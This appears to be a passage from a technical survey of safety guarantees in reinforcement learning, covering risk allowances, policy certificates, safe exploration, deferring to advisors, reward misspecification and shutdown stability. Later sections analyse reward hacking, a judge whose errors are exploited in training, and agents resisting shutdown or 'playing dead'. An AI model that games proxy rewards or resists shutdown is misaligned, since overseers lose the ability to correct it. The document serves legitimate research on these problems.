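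$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\ \le\ q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ \ge\ \beta(s').$$

If the agent randomises, the first condition applies to the average over its actions. Here β is the lowest achievable danger $D^*$, or a slight overestimate of it. The second condition ensures that the agent never commits to a level of safety it can't achieve.

In the two rooms, an agent with an allowance of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which lets it take the fatal action on the left but not on the right. It can also assign 0 and 1, or assign 0.5 to each room and take the fatal action there with probability 0.5. Every safe policy is available, and taking the fatal action in both rooms would require allowances that average 1. In the sequence of two risks, taking the first leaves an allowance of at most (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7 ≈ 0.286, slightly less than the 0.3 needed for the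 second. If the agent declines the first risk, it keeps the full 0.5 and may take the second.

The safety proof needs only the one-step argument, with the allowances as upper bounds on danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the state and its allowance keeps the danger within the overall limit. If β is exact, the best such policy also achieves the same return as the best safe policy of any kind, including those that use the whole history. If β is an overestimate, the return approaches this optimum as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy's danger is strictly below the limit. Without that margin, even a tiny overestimate could leave the agent with no permitted policy.

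The agent can use any standard learning algorithm without knowing the rewards in advance, but it needs to know every transition probability that affects safety. Ordinary value iteration underestimates the lowest danger if stopped early, so the researchers use a variant that also produces an upper bound. They call the assumption of known safety dynamics strong, though most work on shields makes it.

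In six simulated environments with failure limits between 0.1% and 5%, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. The largest environment, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out of the safety calculation. The agent earned clearly higher returns than two standard methods for constrained learning, which learned to respect the limit but collected little reward. The researchers suggest that those methods converge slowly under strict limits, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. Their own agent learned more slowly than one without a safety constraint, especially in a task where the shortest route crossed lava and the agent had to find a way around it.

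This method enforces a whole-run limit, so it permits the behaviour that Ho and colleagues objected to. With a limit of 1%, an agent that takes no risk anywhere else can assign an allowance of 1 to a state it reaches in 1% of runs, and then fail there on purpose. A designer can prevent this by putting a ceiling on the allowances, such as 0.3, or β(*s*′) in states where a danger above 0.3 is unavoidable. The danger from each point the agent reaches would then stay within the ceiling, and the danger from the start would still be at most 1%. The safest action always remains available, because an allowance of β is enough to continue from any state.

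## Can the bound be checked before the agent knows its environment?

The tests in the previous sections judge an action against a reference, such as the optimal value or the lowest achievable danger. So far that reference has come from a model of the environment or from logs of a policy already in use. An agent that starts with neither must learn what its actions do by taking them, and some actions can't be undone.

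### A trap with two actions

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example. An agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state, the trap, and earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. Another environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped.

A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can't tell which first action is right. Suppose it chooses *a* with probability *p*, and γ = 0.8, so the optimal value is 5. Its expected loss is at least 5(1 − *p*) in the first environment and 5*p* in the second. One of these is at least 2.5 whatever *p* is, so no learner can guarantee a smaller tolerance in both environments. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is 100 and no learner can guarantee a tolerance below 50. More computation doesn't help, because the learner can only find out which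 environment it is in by acting, and its first action may be fatal.

A state-wise bound can hide this failure if we apply it only to the states the agent ends up in. The optimal value of the trap is 0, so every policy is optimal from there. In the gap identity, the whole loss comes from the first action, and every later gap is zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to published guarantees that compare the agent only with the best it could still do, because an agent that has ruined everything then counts as successful.

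The assumptions that make a real guarantee possible can be sorted into three groups: that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because someone resets it; that it has prior knowledge of what is safe; or that it can ask for help.

### Certificates issued before each episode

Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, assume resets. The agent works in episodes of *H* steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and every episode begins in the same state $s_0$. Before episode *k*, the algorithm announces its policy $\pi_k$, an interval that contains the policy's expected return, and a number $\varepsilon_k$ such that

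$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\ \le\ \varepsilon_k.$$

The definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates for all episodes are correct. An algorithm could meet this requirement by always outputting $\varepsilon_k=H$, the largest possible loss, so the definition also limits either the sum of the certificates or the number of episodes in which the certificate exceeds any given threshold.

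The algorithm doesn't know $V^*(s_0)$, so it uses an upper bound. It estimates every reward and transition probability from its observations so far, with a margin for error. It then works backwards from the last step, adding the margins, to get upper bounds on the optimal values. At each step, its policy takes the action with the highest upper bound. The algorithm works backwards again for that policy, subtracting the margins, to get a lower bound on the policy's value. If the upper bound at the start is 9.2 and the lower bound is 7.5, the policy's value is at most 1.7 below $V^*(s_0)$.

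Many learning algorithms already compute the upper bound, because trying whatever might be best is an efficient way to explore. Adding the lower bound takes little extra computation, and Dann and colleagues found that it also improves learning, because the difference between the two bounds allows tighter margins.

For *S* states and *A* actions, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most

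$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 25 states, four actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 1, the terms are 40,000 and 20 million. The first term matches the best that any algorithm can do in the worst case, but it is the larger one only when ε is below 1/(*SH*), here 0.002. At ordinary tolerances the second term decides how long the user has to wait.

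A conventional regret bound limits the total loss over many episodes but does not identify the bad ones. A certificate is available before each episode begins, when somebody can still intervene. Dann and colleagues describe a medical system in which each patient is one episode and the patient's background affects how treatments work. After thousands of typical patients, the certificate for an unusual one may still be large, in which case a doctor can take over.

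The published certificate covers only the start state, but the algorithm computes both bounds for every state and step. The difference between them therefore gives a bound for each state, with a tolerance that varies by state. Where the agent has little experience, the tolerance may be nearly the whole range of returns. The certificates also concern expected return, so a good one doesn't rule out an occasional disaster.

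In the two-action trap, the first certificate would be *H*. This warning is accurate, but the agent can improve on it only by acting, and without resets its first action may trap it permanently.

### Violations while learning

Resets also let an agent learn which actions are unsafe by trying them. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much harm this does. Every action has an unknown average cost between 0 and 1, which must not exceed a known threshold τ at any step. An action is safe if its cost is within the threshold and every state it could lead to also has a safe action. This gives a list of permitted actions like the classical shield's, but based on a cost limit instead of a list of bad states.

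Their algorithm starts with every action on the list. It removes an action only when the data show that the cost is too high or that the action can lead to a state with no candidates left. With high probability it never removes a safe action, but it does try unsafe ones. Over *K* episodes, the total excess of cost above the threshold is at most

$$H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2,$$

again apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Cheap steps can't offset expensive ones in this total.

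With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the formula gives about 46,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.46 per decision. After a million episodes it gives about 103,000, or 0.01 per decision. If every action that exceeds the threshold does so by at least some fixed amount, the total grows far more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of *K*.

The other half of the guarantee limits regret against the best safe policy. Zuo and colleagues trace this regret to two sources, the random variation in returns under safe policies and the difficulty of ruling out unsafe actions. They prove that every algorithm's regret must depend on both. A constraint can make the rewards easier to learn, because it may exclude the actions with the most random consequences. If a safe path has at most three random branches, and the values of the states after each branch differ by at most 2, transitions contribute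 at most ¼ × 2² × 3 = 3 to the variance of the return.

The agent doesn't need a safe policy to begin with, only an assurance that one exists from the start state. Earlier methods that avoid violations altogether require more. Some need a known safe action or policy, and another requires knowledge of which transitions are possible and of a part of the environment that is already safe. A declining rate of violations may be acceptable for a robot that someone can repair overnight, but it is little use to an agent that gets only one run.

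### Exploring only where return stays possible

An agent with a single run can still explore if it has some idea of what the environment may be like. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a novice pilot who at first flies a model helicopter low enough to land safely by switching off the engine. Most exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for the helicopter because it can't take off again after a crash.

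Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that return stays likely. The agent has a belief β, a probability distribution over possible environments. It explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time *T*, and then follows a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

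Here δ is a probability of success, so a higher δ is safer.

The same return policy must work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back from some place is either up or left, and the agent has no idea which. A return route exists either way, but if a wrong turn can't be undone, an agent that goes there has only an even chance of getting back.

Averaging the possible environments into one model can be misleading. For example, suppose a room's exit button either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each press works half the time, so an agent that keeps pressing is certain to get out eventually, when its real chance is only 1/2.

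A fixed list of safe states or actions doesn't capture this kind of safety either, because small risks add up over a run, as they did under the δ-shield. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one share an action. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, since it depends on which actions the agent takes and how often.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists for a given belief is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having many possible environments. With a single known model, the corresponding problem is a constrained MDP, which linear programming solves efficiently.

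Their method uses this by returning to the averaged model and adding a penalty for uncertainty. For each state and action, the penalty is the expected amount by which the true transition probabilities fall below their averages, summed over the next states. For the exit button, the average probabilities of leaving and staying are both 1/2. In each possible world one of them is really 0, which is 1/2 too low, so the penalty is 1/2. If *v* is the estimated chance of return from the room, then

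$$v=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\,v-\tfrac12,$$

which gives *v* = 0. The true chance is 1/2, so the estimate is on the safe side, whereas the averaged model without the penalty gives 1. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the penalised estimate never exceeds the true chance. Any policy that passes is safe, though some safe policies fail.

Their experiments used maps with squares of different heights, most of them unseen at the start. A standard explorer moved greedily towards unknown squares and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. The safe explorer avoided moves it might not be able to reverse, and sometimes made them later, once it had seen enough to know they were safe. On one map, a move had an 80% chance of being reversible. The explorer did not make the move with δ = 1, but made it with δ at 0.6 or below, because the method estimated the chance of failure at 40%, twice its true value.

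The agent has to repeat the whole calculation after every step because its belief changes. The method handled grids of up to 5,000 positions (50 × 100). The Pacman environment in the previous section was much larger, with more than 100,000 states, but there the researchers supplied every transition probability that affected safety.

The guarantee can be no better than the agent's belief about its environment. If the agent has no idea which action is the trap, its chance of return after the first step is at most one half, so no policy is safe at a higher level. The ability to return also doesn't guarantee any amount of reward along the way.

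### Deferring to an advisor

Kosoy replaces part of the prior knowledge with an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates, letting the advisor choose the action and observing the choice. In the two-action trap, a competent advisor takes *a* in the first environment and *b* in the second. If the agent knows this, it can delegate once and then safely copy that action forever.

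The advisor has to satisfy two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that loses long-term value.
2. It takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

Kosoy defines long-term value by multiplying ordinary value by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. The multiplication turns a total into a weighted average per step, so a loss that the agent can recover from vanishes in the limit.

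The delivery robot can earn 25 per step indefinitely by going steadily, so its long-term value is 25 whether its battery is full or low. Rushing once doesn't lower this value, because the robot can recharge and resume. Pressing on once when the battery is low strands the robot with probability 1/8, which reduces the long-term value to 7/8 × 25 ≈ 21.9. The first condition therefore rules out only pressing on, as the classical shield does.

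The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. An advisor that always recharges when low but rushes on 95% of its visits to the full state meets both conditions with ε = 0.04. It earns about 19 per step, and an agent that learns from it can approach 25.

The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each of which combines a possible environment with a possible advisor. It divides time into intervals, and in each interval it works as follows:

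1. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current belief, and adopts a policy that is optimal if the hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, it acts.
3. If any remaining hypothesis rules the action out, it delegates.
4. It updates its belief after every step, and drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

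The agent thus never has to measure an action's long-term value. It relies on the advisor's first condition, under which an action the advisor might take can't be a trap. The agent can still take actions it hasn't seen the advisor take in the same state, because evidence from one state can eliminate hypotheses about all the others.

The agent rarely delegates because each delegation helps it learn which of its *N* hypotheses is true, and the amount it can learn about this is limited. It delegates when the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice tends to be evidence against some of them.

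Kosoy proves that in every environment the agent considers possible, its regret against the optimal policy is less than

$$C\left(N^6\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Regret here is also an average per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. The quantity $\bar t$ reflects how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose, |*A*| is the number of actions, and *C* is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 16 times as long, the bound on regret halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles, so the agent delegates on a smaller share of steps as the horizon grows.

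If *C* is 1, then with two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and $\bar t$ = 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 requires a horizon of about ten million steps. With 100 hypotheses, it requires about 10¹⁸ steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible despite traps, but the bound doesn't show that it is practical for more than a few hypotheses.

### Weaknesses of the advisor assumption

The first condition demands a lot of a human advisor. An earlier version, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), already allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. But the advisor must never enter a corrupt state from a sound one, and a near-optimal action that avoids corrupt states must always be available. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for people in the real world. It also excludes the use she cares most about,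 where an AI prevents a catastrophe that its advisor could not.

A weaker requirement on the advisor covers some catastrophes of this kind. It divides the sound states into safe states and dangerous states, and in a dangerous state a catastrophe may occur at any step with a small probability. The advisor must meet the original conditions in safe states, but it may lose long-term value at a low rate in dangerous ones.

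Suppose the only way out of danger is to enter and confirm a code of *n* binary digits. The advisor can recognise the right code but types at random, so it would need about 2ⁿ steps to find it. With 100 digits that is about 10³⁰ steps, so even a catastrophe rate of one in 10¹⁰ per step would make disaster almost certain if the advisor acted alone. The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can enter each one and delegate to the advisor, which confirms the code if it is right and starts deleting it if it is wrong. The agent's chance of disaster tends to zero as the code gets longer and the catastrophe rate falls correspondingly, though the proven bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$.

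A reader with the username michaelcohen objected to the 2017 version because one proof discards every state that the agent can't reach from the start. He thought this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments. This objection appears to be mistaken. The agent can reach both states of the two-action trap from the start, so the proof keeps them, but the environment isn't ergodic because the agent can't leave the trap. He was right, however, to question the remark that standard regret bounds apply only with episodes, and the 2019 paper mentions the other common approach, which is to assume there are no traps.

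A broader difficulty is that hardly any action outside a finite model can be completely reversed. We could instead assume that most reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, but then the guarantee would be only as accurate as that assumption.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's bound depends on a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use such a list. Their agent faces a sequence of *T* situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. The payoff for an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

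To apply an answer in a new situation, the agent needs some notion of similarity. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that using the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own choice in *x*, by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′. For example, the right response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

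The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Otherwise, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension *d*, which means that some learner that sees the right answer after each prediction makes at most *d* mistakes in predicting the mentor, whatever situations come up. Even the rule "treat if the reading is above some cutoff" fails this condition when the cutoff can be any number between 0 and 1. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, covers such rules if the situations are partly random and not too concentrated.

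The 2025 paper gives a general form of the algorithm. An ordinary learning algorithm, which ignores catastrophe, proposes an action. The agent then looks for an earlier situation within distance *r* in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

An action that passes this check reduces safety by at most *Lr*, even if the learner has misjudged what the mentor would do. If the learner is wrong *R* times on average, the total added risk, measured as the sum of the differences in payoff, is at most *LrR*. A smaller *r* lowers the risk but makes more situations count as unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues choose *r* based on the planned run length *T*, so that both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as *T* grows.

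Both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. They shrink much more slowly when *n* is larger.

| Dimensions | Steps for this factor to reach 0.1 | How much longer the run must be to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 16 times |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 256 times |
| 10 | 10²² | about 4 million times |

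The agent must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, though it doesn't have to know *L* or construct the description itself. Plaut and colleagues admit that recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult. For an agent built on a language model, whose situation may be a long document or a conversation, the distance would have to reflect differences in risk, so two instructions that differ only by the word "not" would have to be far apart.

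Their main theorem extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In an MDP with infinitely many states and no resets, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. The agent and mentor each follow their own path from the same start, so the comparison includes all the later effects of an early mistake. The algorithm is unchanged and never uses the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including ones built from the environment's transition probabilities. The proof uses those payoff functions to show that the agent and mentor reach states with nearly the same probabilities.

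The two approaches to getting help measure the agent against different standards. Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum and can greatly outperform its advisor, but the advisor must never make an irreparable mistake. Plaut and colleagues' agent only has to match its mentor, who may be fallible. A run in which the agent repeats the mentor's fatal mistakes still satisfies the guarantee.

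## Does a bound on value rule out catastrophe?

A bound against the optimal value limits catastrophe without mentioning it. By the gap identity, a policy's shortfall from a state is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of its actions. Gaps are never negative, so good actions elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. If the shortfall is at most ε and a catastrophic action has a gap of at least C, then

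$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t\text{ is catastrophic}\}\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The expected discounted number of catastrophic actions is therefore at most ε/C. If the agent can take such an action only once, this number is a discounted probability, with a catastrophe *t* steps away weighted by γ^t. With ε = 1, the bound is 0.1% when C = 1,000 and 20% when C = 5.

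Discounting weakens the limit over long runs. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe within the next 100 steps is at most 0.001/0.99⁹⁹, or 0.27%. Because the bound holds from every state, the chance of taking the catastrophic action is at most 0.1% whenever it is available, so the policy can't simply delay the catastrophe. But the policy can take the action with probability 1 in 100,000 at every step and stay within the limit, which leads to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 100,000 steps.

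### Risks that have no gap

C is the action's gap, which can be much smaller than the loss from the disaster. When the delivery robot presses on with a low battery, its 1/8 chance of stranding reduces its future value by 0.8 × 1/8 × 100 = 10. Without that risk, pressing on would be worth 107, which is 7 more than recharging, so the gap is only 10 − 7 = 3. With a tolerance of 20, ε/C is 6.7, more than the discounted number of steps in an endless run (5), so the limit has no effect.

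If the reward for pressing on were 31 instead of 27, always pressing on would have a value of 31/0.3 = 103.3 from a low battery, compared with 100 for recharging. Pressing on would then be optimal, with a gap of zero, and the bound with no tolerance would require the robot to press on until it was stranded.

Every policy also satisfies the bound in a state where the best and worst policies differ in value by no more than ε. The stranded state is the extreme case, but with a tolerance of 20, the same is true of a state where the best policy earns 15 and the worst earns nothing. The proportional tolerance that Tang and colleagues prefer for sick patients reduces this problem, though it can't help once the optimal value reaches zero.

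### When extra reward pays for extra risk

A comparison with a trusted baseline is weaker, because a new policy can improve on the baseline in some ways and use the improvement to pay for new risks. Suppose the policy's value is at most ε below the baseline's. Then

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\ \le\ \big(V^*(s)-V^{\pi_b}(s)\big)+\varepsilon,$$

so the limit on catastrophic actions rises from ε/C to the baseline's own shortfall plus ε, divided by C. If the baseline earns 50 less than the optimum and C is 1,000, a policy that does no worse than the baseline may still have a 5% discounted chance of catastrophe.

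In the delivery robot example, changing the policy from "rush, recharge" to "rush, press on" raises the value on both a full and a low battery, so the change passes the baseline test even with zero tolerance. But it also raises the probability of eventual stranding from 0 to 1. A bound against the optimum would have excluded the new policy at any tolerance below 10.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) gives each concern its own reward signal. The user still chooses weights and maximises the weighted sum, but the new policy must at least match the baseline on each signal. A large gain on one signal therefore cannot make up for a loss on another, even if the user chose the weights badly. If stranding had its own signal, "rush, press on" would fail this requirement.

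The method extends Soft-SPIBB, which limits how far the policy may depart from the baseline where data are scarce. In each state, it solves a linear program with an added condition for every signal: following the new policy for one step and then the baseline must not lower the estimated return. With a single signal, the original method meets this condition automatically because the baseline is always one of the policies it can choose, but with several signals, maximising their sum could break the condition for one of them. The guarantee holds in every state and for every signal with high probability, up to the same error term as before. Adding signals weakens it only slightly, because the error in the estimated rewards grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of signals.

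### A reward that is slightly wrong everywhere

So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. Now suppose the agent maximises a reward R̂ that differs from the true reward R by at most η for every state and action. The value of any policy then differs by at most η/(1−γ) between the two rewards, as in Brown and colleagues' two-environment test.

If a policy π is within ε of the optimum under R̂, that difference can count against it twice, once for π and once for the truly optimal policy. Therefore

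$$V^*_R(s)-V^\pi_R(s)\ \le\ \varepsilon+\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the reward error adds 2 to the possible shortfall. If ε is 1, the total shortfall can reach 3, which raises the limit on catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3% for C = 1,000 and from 20% to 60% for C = 5.

The extra loss of 2 can occur. Suppose two actions both lead back to the same state, with true rewards of 0.52 and 0.50, and R̂ assigns 0.51 to each, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better action. If it always takes the worse one, it loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2.

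The limit η on reward error must hold in every state, so one large error is enough to raise it. If a designer forgets a penalty of 1,000 for some disaster, η is 1,000 and the formula allows a loss of 200,001. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject a uniform limit on reward error because they find that in many realistic cases the designer's reward, or proxy, differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

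### A reward that is right on average

Developers often learn a reward from human judgements and check it on samples of typical behaviour. This check measures the average error on those samples. A small average error does not give a bound like the one above, because optimising a policy for the learned reward changes which behaviour is typical.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for language models trained against an automated judge. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta\times\text{score}}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A higher β means a weaker penalty.

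In the worked example, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge overrates the bad ones. If it gives them +1 and the original model produces one bad output in 1,000, the judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. With β = 10, however, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by about 22,000, so 96% of the trained model's outputs are bad.

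Their general theorem limits the loss to β/2 times the variance of the judge's error times a coverage factor. This factor is the most that optimising against the judge, the true reward or any mixture of the two can multiply an output's probability under the distribution that supplied the test samples. In the example it is about 957, so we can infer very little about the loss from the small average error.

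Collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow remedy. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad outputs, and each human label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. By another of their theorems, at least 21% of the trained model's outputs will still be bad, with 95% probability, after 1.8 million labels on the original model's outputs. About 20,000 labels are enough if the samples come from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives more weight to outputs that training might make common under some reward close to the judge's.

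The envelope method assumes that the true reward lies within a fixed distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that one usually can't verify this assumption. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced exploitation of its errors, but correcting it with ordinary samples did not.

A few errors can do similar damage in an MDP. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added a bonus to the reward for three state-action pairs. In three versions of the experiment, the best policy under the altered reward ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. The pairs and the size of the bonus were chosen to produce a bad policy, so the result shows how much harm a local error can do, but not how often such harm occurs.

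Keeping the new policy's behaviour close to the behaviour on which the reward was accurate restores a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward error under a base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy's average error differs from the base policy's by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where χ² measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each state and action. In the judge example, with outputs in place of states and actions, σ is 0.063 and χ² is 914, which gives 1.91. That is exactly how far the average error moves. Had training kept χ² below 1, the average error could have moved by no more than 0.063.

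Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising this χ² divergence. The usual penalty in language-model training compares only the probabilities of actions, and a small change in those probabilities can take an agent to very different states. They tested both kinds of penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in language-model training. Penalising changes in the states and actions visited gave a higher true reward in all four settings.

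The proven lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy applies to the average over a run. Higher reward can therefore still offset new risks, and the new policy can still do worse than the base policy in rare states.

### Which policies are in the comparison

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when optimising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. It calls the two rewards hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

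In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because a policy with a higher proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms.

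Allowing randomised policies makes the first proxy hackable too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic four times out of five, has a true reward of 1.8 and a proxy reward of 0.8. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 from both, so it has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the first robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A policy's expected return is the sum of its discounted visits to each state and action, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards weight those visits in essentially different ways, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. A set of policies with room for small changes in every direction must therefore contain a hackable pair, unless one reward gives every policy in the set the same return or the two rewards rank all the policies identically.

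Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't prevent the two rewards from ranking policies differently. In the cleaning example, one robot might skip the attic one time in ten and another might skip the kitchen one time in five. Both are within 0.2 of the best true reward, but the two rewards still rank them in opposite orders.

A finite set of policies may lack the small changes that cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward towards one that reverses some comparison between policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies tie. The reward at that point reverses no comparison, but it isn't equivalent to the original.

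*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, omitted from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in the same order, in the reverse of that order, or as all equal.

Hackability doesn't measure the size of the loss, and Skalse and colleagues note that neither unhackability nor ε-value alignment implies the other. The proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable for a robot that doesn't randomise, yet a robot that maximises it may never clean the kitchen and so lose a third of the true reward. If the proxy instead valued the kitchen at 0.9, it would be hackable among randomised policies, but a robot that maximised it would clean all three rooms and lose nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the bound of 2η/(1−γ). Almost any error reverses some comparison between policies,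 but the bound limits how much true reward can be lost as a result.

The same distinction applies to errors in the model of the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two different transition models also rank some near-optimal policies in opposite orders, with similar exceptions. It then limits the size of the disagreement. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any set of next states, let *h* = 1/(1−γ), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No two policies can then differ by more than

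$$\frac{h(h-1)}{h-1+1/\delta}$$

in both models and in opposite directions. With δ = 0.001, this is 0.09 out of a maximum return of 10 for γ = 0.9, and 9 out of 100 for γ = 0.99.

This limit alone doesn't bound the planner's loss, because the worse policy's value under the wrong model might be only slightly higher. But the formula also gives the largest possible error in any policy's value under that model. A planner can overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one, each by up to that amount, so it can lose at most twice as much, here about 18 for γ = 0.99.

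### When an agent that shuts down keeps doing so

A designer might also ask whether a near-optimal agent that behaves safely in testing will stay safe in a slightly different environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this question in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They focus on whether agents resist shutdown, because a power-seeking agent usually would, since it has no power once it can't act.

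The designer marks some states as safe, such as being switched off, and the agent can't leave a safe state. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is at least V* − ε in every state takes at most N steps on average to reach a safe state, wherever it starts.

For example, suppose an agent has finished its task. At each step, it can switch itself off for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9. A policy that waits with probability *p* at each step has a value of (1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.9*p*), and the optimal value is 1. A policy whose value is within 0.5 of the optimum must have *p* below 0.909, so it waits fewer than 10 steps on average, and the MDP is (10, 0.5)-safe. With a tolerance above 1, the agent could wait forever.

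To compare two MDPs, Gunter and colleagues use a measure from earlier research, called a bisimulation metric. The distance between a state *s* in one and a state *s*′ in the other satisfies

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{c_R\,|R(s,a)-R'(s',a)|+c_T\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P'(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are positive weights that add up to 1. The term $W_d$ is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Two states are therefore close if every action earns similar rewards and leads to states that are themselves close. The distance between the MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest counterpart in the other. The two need not have the same number of states.

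Their theorem states that for every (N, ε)-safe MDP there is some δ > 0 such that any MDP within distance δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, as long as its safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states. In the example, policies within 0.25 of the optimum in a similar enough environment would wait at most 11 steps on average.

The proof matches each state in the new MDP with its counterpart in the old one. Because matched states have similar optimal values, a policy within ε/2 of the optimum in the new MDP corresponds to one within ε of the optimum in the old. Because the states are separated, transition probabilities differ by at most about √δ, which adds at most one step to the average time.

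The theorem fails if the new environment contains an unsafe state that closely resembles a safe one. Gunter and colleagues construct a state in which the agent stays with probability 1 − δ at each step and otherwise becomes active again. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.0001, the agent stays there for 10,000 steps on average, and the state's distance from the real off state is at most about 0.001. They compare this to digital organisms that learned to "play dead" in evolution experiments.

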